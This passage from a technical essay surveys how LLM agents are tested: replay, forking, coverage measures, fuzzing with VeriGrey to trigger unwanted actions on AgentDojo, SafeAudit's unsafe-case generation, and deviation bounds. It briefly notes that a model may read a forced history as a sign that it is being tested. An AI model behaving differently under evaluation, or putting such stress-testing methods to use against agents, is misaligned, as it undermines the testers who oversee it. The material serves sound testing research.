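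Two copies of a run can therefore match on everything the tester checked and still behave differently at the next step. Whether they count as the same depends on what the agent will do next, which the tester usually doesn't know. Liu and Lu chose these examples to explain the mechanism and studied one old version of AppWorld, so their results don't show how often matching copies diverge.

### Copying a live environment

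A tester can copy a running environment instead of rebuilding it. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that copies a whole container, which is an isolated set of programs with its own files and network. The copies share all their memory at first, and the tool duplicates a piece only when one copy writes to it. The tool does not write the entire memory to disk, as some earlier tools do, or need a modified operating system, as others do.

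Guo and colleagues tested it on a chip-design program that takes a long time to load. Saving a session and loading it into a second copy of the program took 86.5 seconds, while forking it took 1.03. On a larger design, forking cut the time from 185.7 seconds to 3. Six copies of the smaller session used 12.2 gigabytes after each had done some work, compared with 27.9 for six independent sessions.

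Forking could make enumeration more practical. VeriSoft restarted the program for every schedule because storing its states took too much memory. Restarting would be very slow for an agent that takes an hour to reach a decision point. The tester could instead stop the agent there, make one copy for each possible action and continue each copy from that point. A fork also copies hidden state inside the container, such as the position of a random number generator, which a reconstruction can get wrong.

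This use is still mostly a proposal. Guo and colleagues replayed fixed commands without a live model, so they measured the overhead of copying tools but not of searching an agent's behavior. A fork also cannot copy anything outside the container. If two branches both refund the same order through a real payment company, the customer gets the money twice. The tester needs a simulated payment system inside the container, and its behavior may differ from the real one's.

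### Repairing a failure or sampling again

When a developer changes an agent's instructions and a failed task then succeeds, the change may have fixed the problem, or the agent may have succeeded by chance. To separate these explanations, Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures from three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. All the agents used the same hosted DeepSeek model at temperature 0.

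Starting the task again reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, compared with 81% when the run was replayed to just before the faulty step and then continued live. The replayed part always matched the recording, but in 71% of cases it covered only two or three steps. Replay's advantage over starting again was about 10 percentage points in those cases and 26 points when it covered at least nine steps.

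After the replayed part, the model and the outside world could behave differently than in the original run. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the new one because it had received too many requests. Another language model judged whether two failures were the same, and an audit suggested that 3% to 7% of its verdicts may have been wrong.

The repair results are a warning to anyone who tests a change by rerunning the agent:

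| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Show the agent its failed answer and ask it to reflect | 3 | 4.3% |
| Give the agent a critic's feedback | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay to a random step and continue | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay to a suspicious step and add a targeted instruction | 1 | 20.2% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than fresh samples. From the 4.3% alone, readers might have credited reflection with repairs that chance would have produced anyway. With a single attempt, the targeted method did clearly better than a fresh sample, but the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of the instruction.

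Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. Some failures are to be expected, because runs selected for having succeeded will include lucky ones. Even so, one success after a change is very weak evidence that the change worked.

A run may be scored as a success even though the agent didn't do the task. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the agents couldn't extract the weather data. One fresh attempt answered 30%, stating that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

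### The probe effect

Debugging code tends to hide timing bugs, a problem programmers call the probe effect. A controlled scheduler largely avoids it by enforcing the order of steps, no matter how long each one takes.

Recording an agent should rarely have much effect on its run. The model never sees the recording, and Chronicle adds only about 23 microseconds per recorded call. By comparison, calls to a small model on a laptop took about three seconds and typically varied by 0.4 seconds anyway. The added delay could matter if a tool was already about to time out.

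Forcing an action is more intrusive, because the model reads its earlier actions at every later step. Suppose the tester makes the refund agent search by surname at step 4. Left alone, the agent might do this mainly when the customer has left out the order number, and it might first write down that reason. If the tester forces the search when the customer has given the number, the model continues from a history it would almost never have produced. It might treat the search as a mistake and check the account more carefully, so that the test underestimates the danger, or it might continue carelessly, so that the test overestimates it. The model might also take such a history as a sign that it is being tested.

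The size of this effect is an open question. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, in the Gemini documentation, explains how to insert a tool call that Gemini did not generate. It describes this as a last resort because it "will negatively impact model performance". It gives no figures, and a tester can't infer from a general loss of performance whether the agent will become more or less careful. A useful experiment would compare how an agent behaves after a forced action with how it behaves after choosing the same action itself.

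The tester can often avoid the problem by sampling the chosen step repeatedly until the model takes the unusual action without help, then continuing from there. The model's probabilities depend only on its input text, and an ordinary run could have produced this text. An action with a probability of 0.02 would take 50 samples on average, but each sample repeats only one step, not the whole run. This won't work for an action that the model almost never takes.

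The probe effect matters much less when the tester only wants to check the harness. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the model with scripted replies so that a test can always trigger the tool call it needs. Such a test has no model that could react to the artificial history.

### Open weights and hosted models

A tester who has a model's weights can control its runs almost as closely as CHESS controls threads. The tester can read the probability of every token, choose any token and repeat a run from its seed. Storing the outputs is still wise, because a new chip or software version can make the same seed produce a different run.

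Hosted models allow much less control. Microsoft warns that the OpenAI models it hosts can give different outputs even when the seed and the reported system configuration are the same. Some models no longer let users choose the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models reject the setting, while DeepSeek's accepts but ignores it. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a non-default temperature.

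Providers have also restricted how callers can force an action. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a caller can't require that model to use a tool. Anthropic also checks whether the history before a stored piece of the model's reasoning has changed, and on newer accounts a change causes an error by default. A tester who rewrites step 4 therefore can't keep the model's reasoning from steps 5 to 12, but should still be able to discard those steps and continue from step 4. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar restriction for Gemini 3, where the system rejects requests that return the model's tool calls without the encrypted record of its reasoning.

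| Kind of control | Open weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Restore the environment and sample again | Yes, and a seed can repeat the sample | Yes, but the same sample may not come back |
| Force a chosen action | Any action, with its original probability known | Scripted replies for testing the harness; limited when the model has to continue |

In both cases, the tester controls the environment as long as it runs in a sandbox. A company that uses a hosted model can therefore enumerate tool errors and timeouts, or randomise them with probabilities it chooses, but it can only sample most of the model's own choices.

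## What would count as covering an agent's behaviour?

A tester who can replay and force an agent's steps still has to decide when to stop testing. For ordinary programs, testers often base that decision on coverage, which is the share of some set, such as the program's lines, that the tests have exercised. A coverage measure is useful only if testers can count the set and have reason to think that exercising its members exposes faults. Lines of code meet both conditions, if only weakly, because a test can't find a fault in a line it never runs.

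Agent testing has no agreed measure of coverage. Huo and colleagues report that developers use their own judgment on each project, for example by trying known edge cases, sampling trajectories or grouping similar user requests.

Any proposed measure also has to be checked by comparing sets of tests that take the same resources to run, to see whether the sets with higher coverage find more failures. Running more tests usually raises coverage and also finds more failures, so the two tend to rise together even if coverage is useless as a guide.

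### Too many texts to count

For threads, the obvious unit of coverage is the schedule. If a search finishes within its preemption bound, the tester can say exactly which schedules the tests covered.

The counterpart for an agent would be every text its model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token messages. Any set of tests covers a share so close to zero that careful and careless testing would get nearly the same score. Most differences between these texts don't matter, so a tester would want to group equivalent texts and try one from each group.

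### Why one agent's steps are rarely independent

Partial-order reduction does this for threads by grouping schedules that differ only in the order of independent steps. Two steps are independent if neither can block the other and they lead to the same state in either order. If one thread reads a file of refund rules and another reads a file of customer notes, the reads are independent, so a tool needs to try only one order.

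Now suppose a single agent reads both files. Each result goes into its context, the text the model receives at the next step. If the agent reads the rules first, it finds that refunds after 30 days need a manager's approval, and it may then search the notes for the purchase date. If it reads the notes first, it may find that a colleague has already promised the refund, and pay it without opening the rules. Reading the notes first can therefore prevent the agent from reading the rules, so the two reads are not independent.

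Even if the agent always reads both files, the order in which it reads them determines whether the rules or the notes come first in its context. The model computes its next probabilities from that text, so the agent may act differently depending on the order. Because the context is part of the agent's state, the two orders lead to different states, although neither read changed anything in the environment.

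There are exceptions. Many models can request several tool calls in one output. If the harness always adds the results in the order of the requests, it makes no difference which read finishes first, and the reads are independent in the usual sense. (Two separate agents, each with its own context, are also closer to threads.)

A tester with access to the model's probabilities could check for approximate independence by giving the model both versions of the context and comparing its probabilities for the next action. But small differences at one step can grow over later steps, as they did in the two Django runs, so testing one order would guarantee nothing about the agent's behaviour in the other.

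### Grouping runs by their effects

Another option is to ignore the context and treat two runs as equivalent if they make the same changes to the environment. This produces a manageable number of groups. The hypothetical refund agent has only two, since it pays either the right customer or the wrong one.

The guarantee is lost, though. With partial-order reduction, a completed run shows the tool which steps to reorder to reach a different group. A run in which the refund agent pays the right customer doesn't show the tester how to make it pay the wrong person. The tester covers one of the two groups on the first run, and can cover the other only by seeing the agent pay the wrong person. The coverage figure then adds nothing, because the test has already found the failure.

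Grouping runs by database state is worse when it's done partway through. Unlike two schedules that bring a program to the same state, two agent runs that leave the same database have different possible futures, because their contexts differ. Before the payment, none of the refund agent's steps changes the database, so a run that has matched the wrong customer falls into the same group as one that has matched the right customer. A tester who continued only one run from the group might drop the one with the wrong customer.

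### Counting tool calls

Most of the measures proposed for agents count tool calls, which are much easier to list than texts. The simplest is tool coverage:

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\text{tools that the agent used in at least one test}}{\text{tools available to it}}$$

Suppose the refund agent has five tools: order lookup, surname search, a policy reader, account comparison and refund payment. Of its unusual actions, suppose only the two slips change which tools it calls. A run that follows the default uses every tool except surname search, so its tool coverage is 80%. The agent searches by surname in 2% of runs, so 149 runs give a 95% chance of seeing that search and reaching full coverage. Those same runs have only about a 6% chance of including a payment to the wrong customer.

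Part of the trouble is that one of the slips is an omission. The agent skips the account comparison, and a list of the tools it used can't show that it failed to use one at the right moment.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, count pairs of consecutive calls instead. With $M$ different calls available, their adjacent transition coverage is

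$$\text{ATC} = \frac{\text{different pairs of consecutive calls}}{M^2}.$$

With five tools, the refund agent has 25 possible pairs. Four kinds of run cover them as follows:

| Run | Tool calls | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Default at every step | lookup, policy, comparison, payment | 3 |
| Surname search only | search, policy, comparison, payment | 1 |
| Skipped comparison only | lookup, policy, payment | 1 |
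| Both slips | search, policy, payment | 0 |

The run that pays the wrong customer adds no coverage, because two harmless runs already covered both of its pairs. The failure depends on a combination of two choices that are far apart, which a measure based on neighboring calls can't detect. Full coverage isn't a sensible goal either, because one of the 25 pairs is two payments in a row, which a good agent would never make.

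Huang and colleagues used the measure on tests, not on agent runs. Their tool, StateGen, generates short programs that make a series of calls and turns them into written coding tasks for language models. When picking the next call, it favors rarely used pairs in which one call affects data that the other needs. On three sets of five or six calls, it reached higher adjacent coverage with fewer programs than the same tool without this guidance. GPT-4.1, asked to write the programs directly, did worse than both. This is good evidence that StateGen produces varied tasks. The best model solved only 56% of the tasks, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether more varied sets of tasks exposed more of its mistakes.

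### Using tool calls to guide a search

The full sequence of calls does distinguish the failing run in the table from the other three. Because an agent can keep calling tools, there is no fixed number of possible sequences from which to calculate a percentage covered, but sequences can still guide a search.

Many security testers use coverage this way for ordinary programs, in a method called greybox fuzzing. A tool randomly changes a program's input and keeps any input that reaches a new branch of the code, because further changes to it may reach more. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriGrey* that code branches are a poor signal for agents. An agent may run much the same harness code whether it reads a file or overwrites one, and the model's output determines which it does.

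VeriGrey, their tool for security testing, therefore uses tool calls:

1. It wraps each tool so that every call's name and arguments go into a log.
2. After a run, it compares the sequence of calls with all those it has seen before.
3. If the sequence is new, it keeps the input that led to it for further variation.
4. It makes more variations of an input that led to a new tool, a new pair of consecutive calls or a new sequence.

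For the refund agent, such a tool might find that a message without an order number leads to the surname search. If the agent searched by surname in half of the runs with that message, and still skipped the comparison in 2%, it would pay the wrong customer once in 100 runs instead of once in 2,500.

Zhang and colleagues tested the signal in 97 campaigns on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each campaign allowed at most 100 runs of the agent to trigger as many unwanted actions as possible from a fixed list. VeriGrey triggered an average of 70.7% of them with the signal and 59.6% without it. For the actions the benchmark rates as hard, the figures were 43.3% and 21.6%.

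This is the best evidence, among the measures proposed for agents, that coverage helps find failures at a similar cost. But coverage may not account for all of the improvement, because the full version of VeriGrey also shows the log of tool calls to the language model that writes the next variation, while the reduced version doesn't use the log. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of keeping inputs that led to new sequences from the benefit of giving the model more information.

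A similar tool for systems of several agents, *FLARE* (2026), consistently reached higher coverage than three other fuzzers. But many of the systems were so simple that ordinary runs reached basic coverage. Testers can no longer use a measure to decide where to look once it is near its maximum.

### A five-part score

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing tool, combines tool coverage with four other measures, all between 0 and 1:

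| Part | How AgentAssay calculates it |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used, divided by tools available |
| Paths | Different sequences of actions and tools seen, divided by an estimate of how many are possible |
| States | $1-e^{-s/\lambda}$, where $s$ is the number of different states seen, after merging similar ones, and $\lambda$ is the number the tester expects |
| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried, such as a refund of zero, divided by all those listed |
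| Models | Language models tested, divided by those the agent is meant to support |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five parts, which is the fifth root of their product. If any part is zero, the overall score is zero.

Path coverage needs an estimate because nobody knows how many paths a real agent could take. AgentAssay can borrow a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests have shown $d$ different paths, of which $f_1$ appeared once and $f_2$ appeared twice, the estimated total is

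$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The refund agent shows how far off this can be, since its true number of paths is known. If every different action makes a different path, 2,000 runs would produce about 371 different paths on average, with about 286 appearing once and 38 appearing twice. The formula then gives a total of roughly 1,450, so path coverage would be about 26%. In fact the agent has about 3.5 billion paths. Almost all of them are too improbable to affect the counts, so the formula works better as a lower limit than as an estimate. The measure can also fall when a test finds a new path, as Bhardwaj notes, because a path seen once raises the estimated total.

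A more useful calculation divides the 286 paths seen once by the 2,000 runs. This is a standard estimate of the chance that the next run will take a new path, and it comes to about 14%. If all the paths seen so far are safe, the agent's failure rate is probably not much above 14%. Counting failures gives a much tighter limit on that rate. A tester who has seen none in 2,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that it is below about 0.15%.

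State coverage depends heavily on $\lambda$, a number the tester chooses. After testing reaches 50 different states, coverage is 63% if $\lambda$ is 50 and 39% if $\lambda$ is 100. Bhardwaj acknowledges that setting $\lambda$ properly requires testing the agent first.

Bhardwaj also states that tests with higher coverage will find at least as many faults on average as tests with lower coverage, and cites his experiments as confirmation. In those 5,250 runs, he measured tokens, cost, response time and whether the tool recorded each trajectory. He did not compare the faults found at different levels of coverage, so the claim remains untested.

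### Covering written instructions

Developers often give agents skills, which are reusable instruction documents for a kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) counts how many of these instructions a run tests. It rewrites each instruction as a constraint with a condition and a required behavior. For example, when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use Excel formulas.

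A run covers the constraint if its condition arises. The constraint then gets a "pass" if the agent did what it required and a "fail" if not. An agent that never adds calculated values has neither followed nor broken the instruction, and the constraint counts as not covered. The measure is

$$\text{skill coverage} = \frac{\text{constraints with a pass or a fail}}{\text{all constraints}}.$$

Tan and colleagues applied this to SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with 202 associated skills. A language model extracted candidate constraints, and people corrected them, leaving 4,283. Another model judged whether runs covered these constraints. On a sample of 359 cases, it agreed with people 89% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 98% of the time.

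Five combinations of agent and model attempted every task three times, and average coverage ranged from 38.7% to 45.5%. The combination with the lowest coverage solved 53% of the tasks, while the one with the highest solved 40%. Within each combination, successful runs covered about ten percentage points more than unsuccessful ones, perhaps because an agent that gives up or goes wrong early reaches fewer of the conditions.

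Tan and colleagues did not test whether tasks with higher skill coverage expose more failures. They used the "fail" labels to revise skills, emphasizing the instructions that agents had broken, and the agents then solved an average of 16% of the tasks they had previously failed. The comparison does not include failed tasks rerun with the original skills, some of which would probably have succeeded by chance, as some failed web tasks did in Luan and colleagues' study.

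The refund agent's instruction to compare accounts before paying would count as covered after a single run, because its condition arises in every run. That run would pass with probability 0.98. A single run is therefore unlikely to reveal that an agent occasionally breaks an instruction, so a tester would have to record each instruction's pass rate.

The labels would instead be valuable because they provide a better oracle. The agent skips the comparison in one run out of 50 but pays the wrong customer in only one out of 2,500, so a check on the instruction itself would catch the weakness about 50 times sooner than a check on the payment records. Even a tester who never calculated coverage could get this benefit.

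### Covering the model or the harness

A tester can, at least in principle, count a language model's internal parts. For small neural networks, researchers have measured which artificial neurons a set of inputs activates. According to *RACC* (2026), this takes too much computation to be practical for language models. RACC instead measures coverage along a few directions in the model's internal representations that correspond to safety concepts. This requires access to the model's internals, and it measures the variety of the inputs more than that of an agent's actions.

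The harness is more promising, because it is ordinary code with a definite number of branches. Not all of it is specific to agents, so Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, single out the part that depends on what the model writes. A line belongs to this part if its data, or the decision to run it, comes from a model output, either directly or through other code. Examples include the code that reads a tool call, checks its parameters or decides whether to continue. The measure is then

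$$\frac{\text{model-dependent branches that some test takes}}{\text{all model-dependent branches}},$$

with a matching version for lines.

Xiong and colleagues examined the existing tests of ten popular open-source agents. On average, 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches depended on model output. The researchers also inserted small artificial faults into that code and checked how many made a test fail:

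| Model-dependent code | Average | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines covered | 44% | 5% | 93% |
| Branches covered | 41% | 7% | 83% |
| Inserted faults detected | 34% | 4% | 71% |

About 26% of the inserted faults went undetected even though the tests ran the code containing them. A test can evidently miss a fault in a line it runs if it doesn't check the result.

In a sample of 700 conditions in this code, the tests tried every outcome for 26% and never reached another 50%. They covered tool-call handling, where developers know the format in advance, better than error recovery and the coordination of an agent's steps. The latter two depend on what happened earlier in the run, so a test has to construct a plausible history first.

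Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code. It gives that model guidance on what the harness's components expect from one another, so that the tests use realistic data. They compared it with a version without this guidance and with the best general-purpose tools, using 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. Each tool received the location of the bug but no description of it:

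| Tool | Bugs found, out of 250 | Total cost | Cost per bug found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | $77.58 | $1.80 |
| HarnessTester without the guidance | 15 | $64.92 | $4.33 |
| General-purpose tools | 2 | $21.68 | $10.84 |

In a separate test with two hours per agent, HarnessTester also raised coverage about twice as much as the version without guidance did. The tool with higher coverage therefore found more bugs for the money spent. Coverage may not be why, because realistic test data would help a tool both reach more code and recognize a wrong result there.

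HarnessTester found 88 previously unreported bugs in current versions of the agents, and developers have confirmed 69 of them. One browser-controlling agent was supposed to remove passwords and other secrets from its saved history, but it missed any secret in a list inside another list. Such bugs don't depend on the model's probabilities, and a scripted model reply can trigger them every time.

Harness coverage is therefore a reasonable measure for one part of an agent. It would not help find the refund agent's failure, because it is the model that skips the comparison, and the harness has no faulty branch for a test to reach.

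### Auditing a safety benchmark

Coverage can also describe a benchmark. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to find out how much unsafe behavior three benchmarks for tool-using agents leave out. Nobody can list all unsafe behavior, so they used the benchmarks' own cases as a reference. Their method, SafeAudit, works roughly as follows:

1. A language model turns each benchmark case into a specific rule that would have prevented the unsafe action. A selection step and a human review then reduce these to a short list.
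2. Another model lists possible sequences of tool calls, considers how each could go wrong, and writes realistic user requests that might lead there. The users are not malicious.
3. The agent attempts these new cases with the rules added to its instructions.
4. A case counts as uncovered if the agent still acts unsafely after receiving every rule.

In one uncovered case, a user wanted the agent to reply to an invoice email and use the payment link in it. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, forwarded one.

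Chen and colleagues compared SafeAudit with two other ways of writing cases, using 500 cases per method in each of 12 simulated environments. Averaged over the environments, the share of uncovered cases was:

| Model running the agent | Model asked directly for unsafe cases | Cases written from a list of risks | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 30% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9% | 19% | 30% |
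| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 19% |

SafeAudit had the highest share in 31 of the 36 combinations of model and environment. All three methods used the same number of cases, so this is fair evidence that working through sequences of tool calls exposes more unsafe behavior than asking a model for examples. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure the share of possible sequences covered.

The shares are weaker evidence of how complete the benchmarks are. An agent may act unsafely because no rule applied or because it ignored one that did, and weaker models probably ignore more rules. With GPT-5, the uncovered share was between 7% and 13% in the five environments tested, even though the benchmark was the same. Chen and colleagues also compared the unsafe patterns and classed about 11% as new.

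They also found that the uncovered share rose as they added cases and then leveled off. The share can level off while each new batch of cases still contains new kinds of failure, so a plateau does not show that the search has found nearly everything.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

There is little evidence on agents. In ordinary code, where researchers can count faults more easily, the results are mixed even for coverage measures that testers have used for decades.

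*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined code written by language models. The share of lines covered, the share of branches covered and the share of inserted faults detected were all unreliable guides to whether the tests would find the code's real faults. Tests written by language models often made the faulty code produce a wrong result but failed to detect it.

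*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) offers a likely explanation. When a model writes tests to reach uncovered lines, it tends to accept what the code does as correct. Tests written this way detected only 18% of the faults in one benchmark and 24% in another. The paper instead measures how well the tests cover the prompt from which the code was written. Test sets with higher prompt coverage found more faults, even when compared with sets of the same size, which supports counting requirements rather than code. Agent coverage measures need the same kind of comparison, and skill coverage may be the best candidate because it is the closest equivalent to prompt coverage.

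The unit used to compare testing methods can also change which one performs better. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026) compared language models with random key presses for testing text-based programs. Among the methods that used a language model, the one with the highest line coverage had a yield of 9.0% real faults per run, compared with 15.2% for random testing. But the methods guided by a model found more faults per key press. Each step an agent takes may cost money, so a tester would have to decide whether to compare methods per run, per token or per dollar.

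Supporters of coverage can fairly reply that low coverage is informative even when high coverage is not. If no test has ever led an agent to call the tool that deletes accounts, a thousand successful runs provide no evidence about whether it uses that tool safely. Tan and colleagues recommend treating uncovered instructions as a list of tasks to write next. The half of the sampled harness conditions that no test reached could be treated the same way.

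This use of coverage also needs only stored trajectories. After 50 runs of the refund agent, there is a 36% chance that it has never searched by surname. A tester who saw that gap could write a request with no order number, or force the search, instead of waiting for it to happen. But a tester can find gaps only in what someone thought to count. A list of tools would reveal the missing surname search, but the tester would find the skipped comparison only if they had also listed the instruction to make it.

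## Do agent failures need only a few unusual choices?

Preemption bounding works well even though it covers only a tiny part of a large program's schedules. Most known concurrency bugs depend on the order of just a few steps, so a search that skips the complicated schedules misses few bugs. If most agent failures similarly need only one or two unusual actions, a tester could try every run that departs from the agent's normal behavior once or twice and ignore the rest.

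### How few steps most thread bugs involve

In *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), the best-known evidence on threads, Lu, Park and colleagues examined 105 bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. For each bug, they looked for the smallest set of operations whose order alone guarantees the failure. Of the 74 bugs that were not deadlocks, 22 depended on the order of two memory accesses, 33 on three, 12 on four and 7 on more than four. For 30 of the 31 deadlocks, the order of at most four operations that take or release a resource was enough. One of the MySQL bugs is almost identical to the pointer example.

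At most two threads mattered in 101 of the 105 bugs, although the servers can run hundreds. Lu and colleagues explain that heavy load often makes such bugs appear sooner because it causes more switches between threads. The bugs still usually depend on the order in which just two threads act.

Lu and colleagues' sample probably favors simple bugs. They searched bug databases for words such as "race" and "deadlock", then picked about 500 reports that clearly explained the cause and included a fix. Bugs that need ten accesses in a particular order are harder to diagnose, so fewer of them would have qualified. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar keyword search and found that one or two threads can trigger 98.5% of 200 kernel bugs. But 27.5% of the bugs appear only when a specific interrupt occurs, and a tool that controls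 only threads cannot make that happen.

Even when a bug needs few preemptions, there may be too many places to put them to test them all. Bindal, Bansal and Lal (2012) calculate in *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* that four threads of 10,000 instructions each have on the order of a billion schedules with two preemptions. They therefore preempt threads only where the threads use one or two chosen variables, then repeat the search with other variables.

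### A bound on deviations

For an agent, the equivalent of delay bounding would be a deviation bound, a limit on how many times a run may depart from its default action. The default at each decision point is the most probable action given the run's history. After a deviation, the run continues with the defaults for its new history.

Limited discrepancy search is a precedent for this idea outside concurrency. *A Generic Complete Anytime Beam Search for Optimal Decision Tree* (2025) describes a version that builds decision trees. With a limit of zero, the search takes its preferred option at every step, and raising the limit lets it explore more alternatives.

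If a run has $n$ decision points with $a$ unusual actions at each, the number of runs with at most $c$ deviations is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{c}\binom{n}{j}a^{j}.$$

The refund agent has 20 decision points and two unusual actions at each, which gives:

| Deviations allowed | Runs to try | Share of ordinary runs that these account for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 44.2% |
| 1 | 41 | 81.0% |
| 2 | 801 | 95.6% |
| 3 | 9,921 | 99.3% |
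| No limit | about 3.5 billion | 100% |

The agent pays the wrong customer when it makes two particular slips, so a search with a bound of two is certain to find the failure within 801 runs. 801 ordinary runs would have a 27% chance of finding it.

The search is much less useful for showing that failures are rare. If the agent had passed all 9,921 runs with at most three deviations, the tester would know that its failure rate was no higher than 0.7%, the share of ordinary runs that the search left out. But if it had passed 9,921 ordinary runs, the tester could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.03%.

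A tester could also choose the deviations at random, much as PCT chooses its priority changes. There are 190 ways to pick two of the 20 steps and four combinations of unusual actions for each pair of steps, which makes 760 possible pairs of deviations. Only one of them pays the wrong customer, so each run has a 1 in 760 chance of hitting the failure. A tester would need about 2,300 of these runs for a 95% chance of finding it, compared with about 7,500 ordinary runs.

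More deviations would find this failure even faster, because in this example an extra deviation never prevents it. If the tester picked among the three actions with equal probability at every step, one run in nine would pay the wrong customer. But such a run would deviate from the default about 13 times on average, and a real agent made to deviate that often would probably fail in many ways that no customer would ever see. Limiting deviations keeps the test runs close to what the agent actually does. It also makes a failure easier to explain, just as limiting preemptions does for a concurrency bug.

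### What the refund example makes easy

The refund agent has only two unusual actions at each step, but real agents can have many more. The coding agent in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes 61 steps on average. If each step had ten alternatives worth trying, a search with a bound of two would need 183,611 runs. At $5 a run, the low end of Bhardwaj's estimate, that would cost more than $900,000. Forking a run at each deviation would reduce the cost somewhat, because the runs share their early steps. The tester could also borrow Bindal and colleagues' idea and allow deviations only at some decision points, such as those that affect a payment.

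Ten alternatives may also be too few, because an action can be any text. Counting unusual tokens instead of actions doesn't help, because two runs that diverge within the first few tokens will differ in many tokens by the end, and most of those differences are harmless. The tester therefore has to group texts into actions, which is difficult.

The default must also be repeatable, or the tester can't reliably return to it or count how many times a run has left it. Even with a repeatable default, the count is misleading when two actions are nearly tied. An action with probability 0.49 isn't unusual, but it counts as a deviation just as an action with probability 0.0001 does. A tester who can read the model's probabilities could instead try the most probable runs first, which isn't possible with threads.

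Finally, the refund agent's decision points stay the same after a deviation. Whatever happens at step 4, step 13 is still the account comparison. A real agent that has searched by surname might ask the customer for an address and never reach a similar step. The tester's search can still branch at whatever decision points come up, but the tester can't work out in advance how many runs it will take, and the probability of 1 in 760 would no longer hold.

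### Failures that turn on one decision

Several studies have found single decisions that seem to determine whether an agent succeeds. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attempts at the same software or machine-learning task to find forks, points where two attempts that had been equivalent until then took different directions and one ended better. It also included cases where an agent took a wrong direction, noticed the problem and recovered. Each of the resulting 502 forks had one direction labeled as better. Two people reviewed 100 of these after seeing how the attempts turned out, and 170 of their 172 clear judgments agreed with the label.

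These forks show that one decision can matter a great deal, but they can't show how often it does, because they aren't a random sample of failures. A language model proposed 4,657, and the filters removed about 89% of them, including any where the outcome didn't clearly support the label. Each comparison also usually involves one recorded attempt in each direction, so some of the difference could come from chance later in the run.

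The worse direction at a fork may not be unusual, either. Pan and colleagues asked 14 models to choose between the two directions without seeing what followed, and the best model was right 59.7% of the time. A model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. If the worse direction looks as sensible as the better one, it may well be the agent's default choice.

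Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, ran something close to a search with one deviation, though to train a model rather than test one. They let an agent attempt a task in a simulated environment, then restored the environment to selected points in that attempt. At each point, they sampled other actions from the same model and continued each branch by always taking the highest-scoring token. They never branched again from a branch. A program then checked whether each branch had completed the task.

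This produced 1,150 pairs of actions in which one led to success and the other to failure. Because everything before the fork and the rule for continuing were the same, this is good evidence that a single choice can change the result. However, some of the pairs show a choice rescuing a failing run rather than spoiling a successful one. Sampling a few alternatives will also rarely find an action with a probability of one in a thousand, which enumeration would include. Still, the experiment shows that the tools for testing with a bound of one already exist, at least for simulated environments.

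An outside disturbance can have a similar effect. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a monitor interrupted agents when it predicted they would fail. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, in runs that would have succeeded immediately. Making an agent redo its first step often led it to abandon a correct answer and start searching unnecessarily. These searches triggered further interruptions, so the first interruption was not always the only cause of the harm.

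### Why one repair does not mean one cause

Other researchers start from a failed run and look for a single step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggested up to three small corrections for each step. Correcting one step turned 555 of 1,299 failures (43%) into successes. The share ranged from 22% for hard questions that required web searches to 52% for grade-school math.

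Only the programming tasks, where the figure was 41%, used real re-execution to check the result. (The paper lists 523 successes and 488 failures for those tasks, which is more than the 947 tasks it reports.) On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The model that wrote the corrections was also told that the run had failed, so it may have suggested actions that the agent would almost never take. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, which continued the runs live, one targeted change repaired only 20% of failures.

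Even a perfect repair experiment measures how many deviations must be corrected to prevent a failure, while a deviation bound depends on how many are needed to cause it. The refund agent has to make two slips to pay the wrong customer, but correcting either one prevents the payment. A tester who saw only the repair might conclude that one deviation had caused the failure and choose a bound of one, which would miss it. The tester can also overestimate the number. If either of two slips is enough to cause a failure and a run contains both, the tester has to correct both, although one would have caused the failure.

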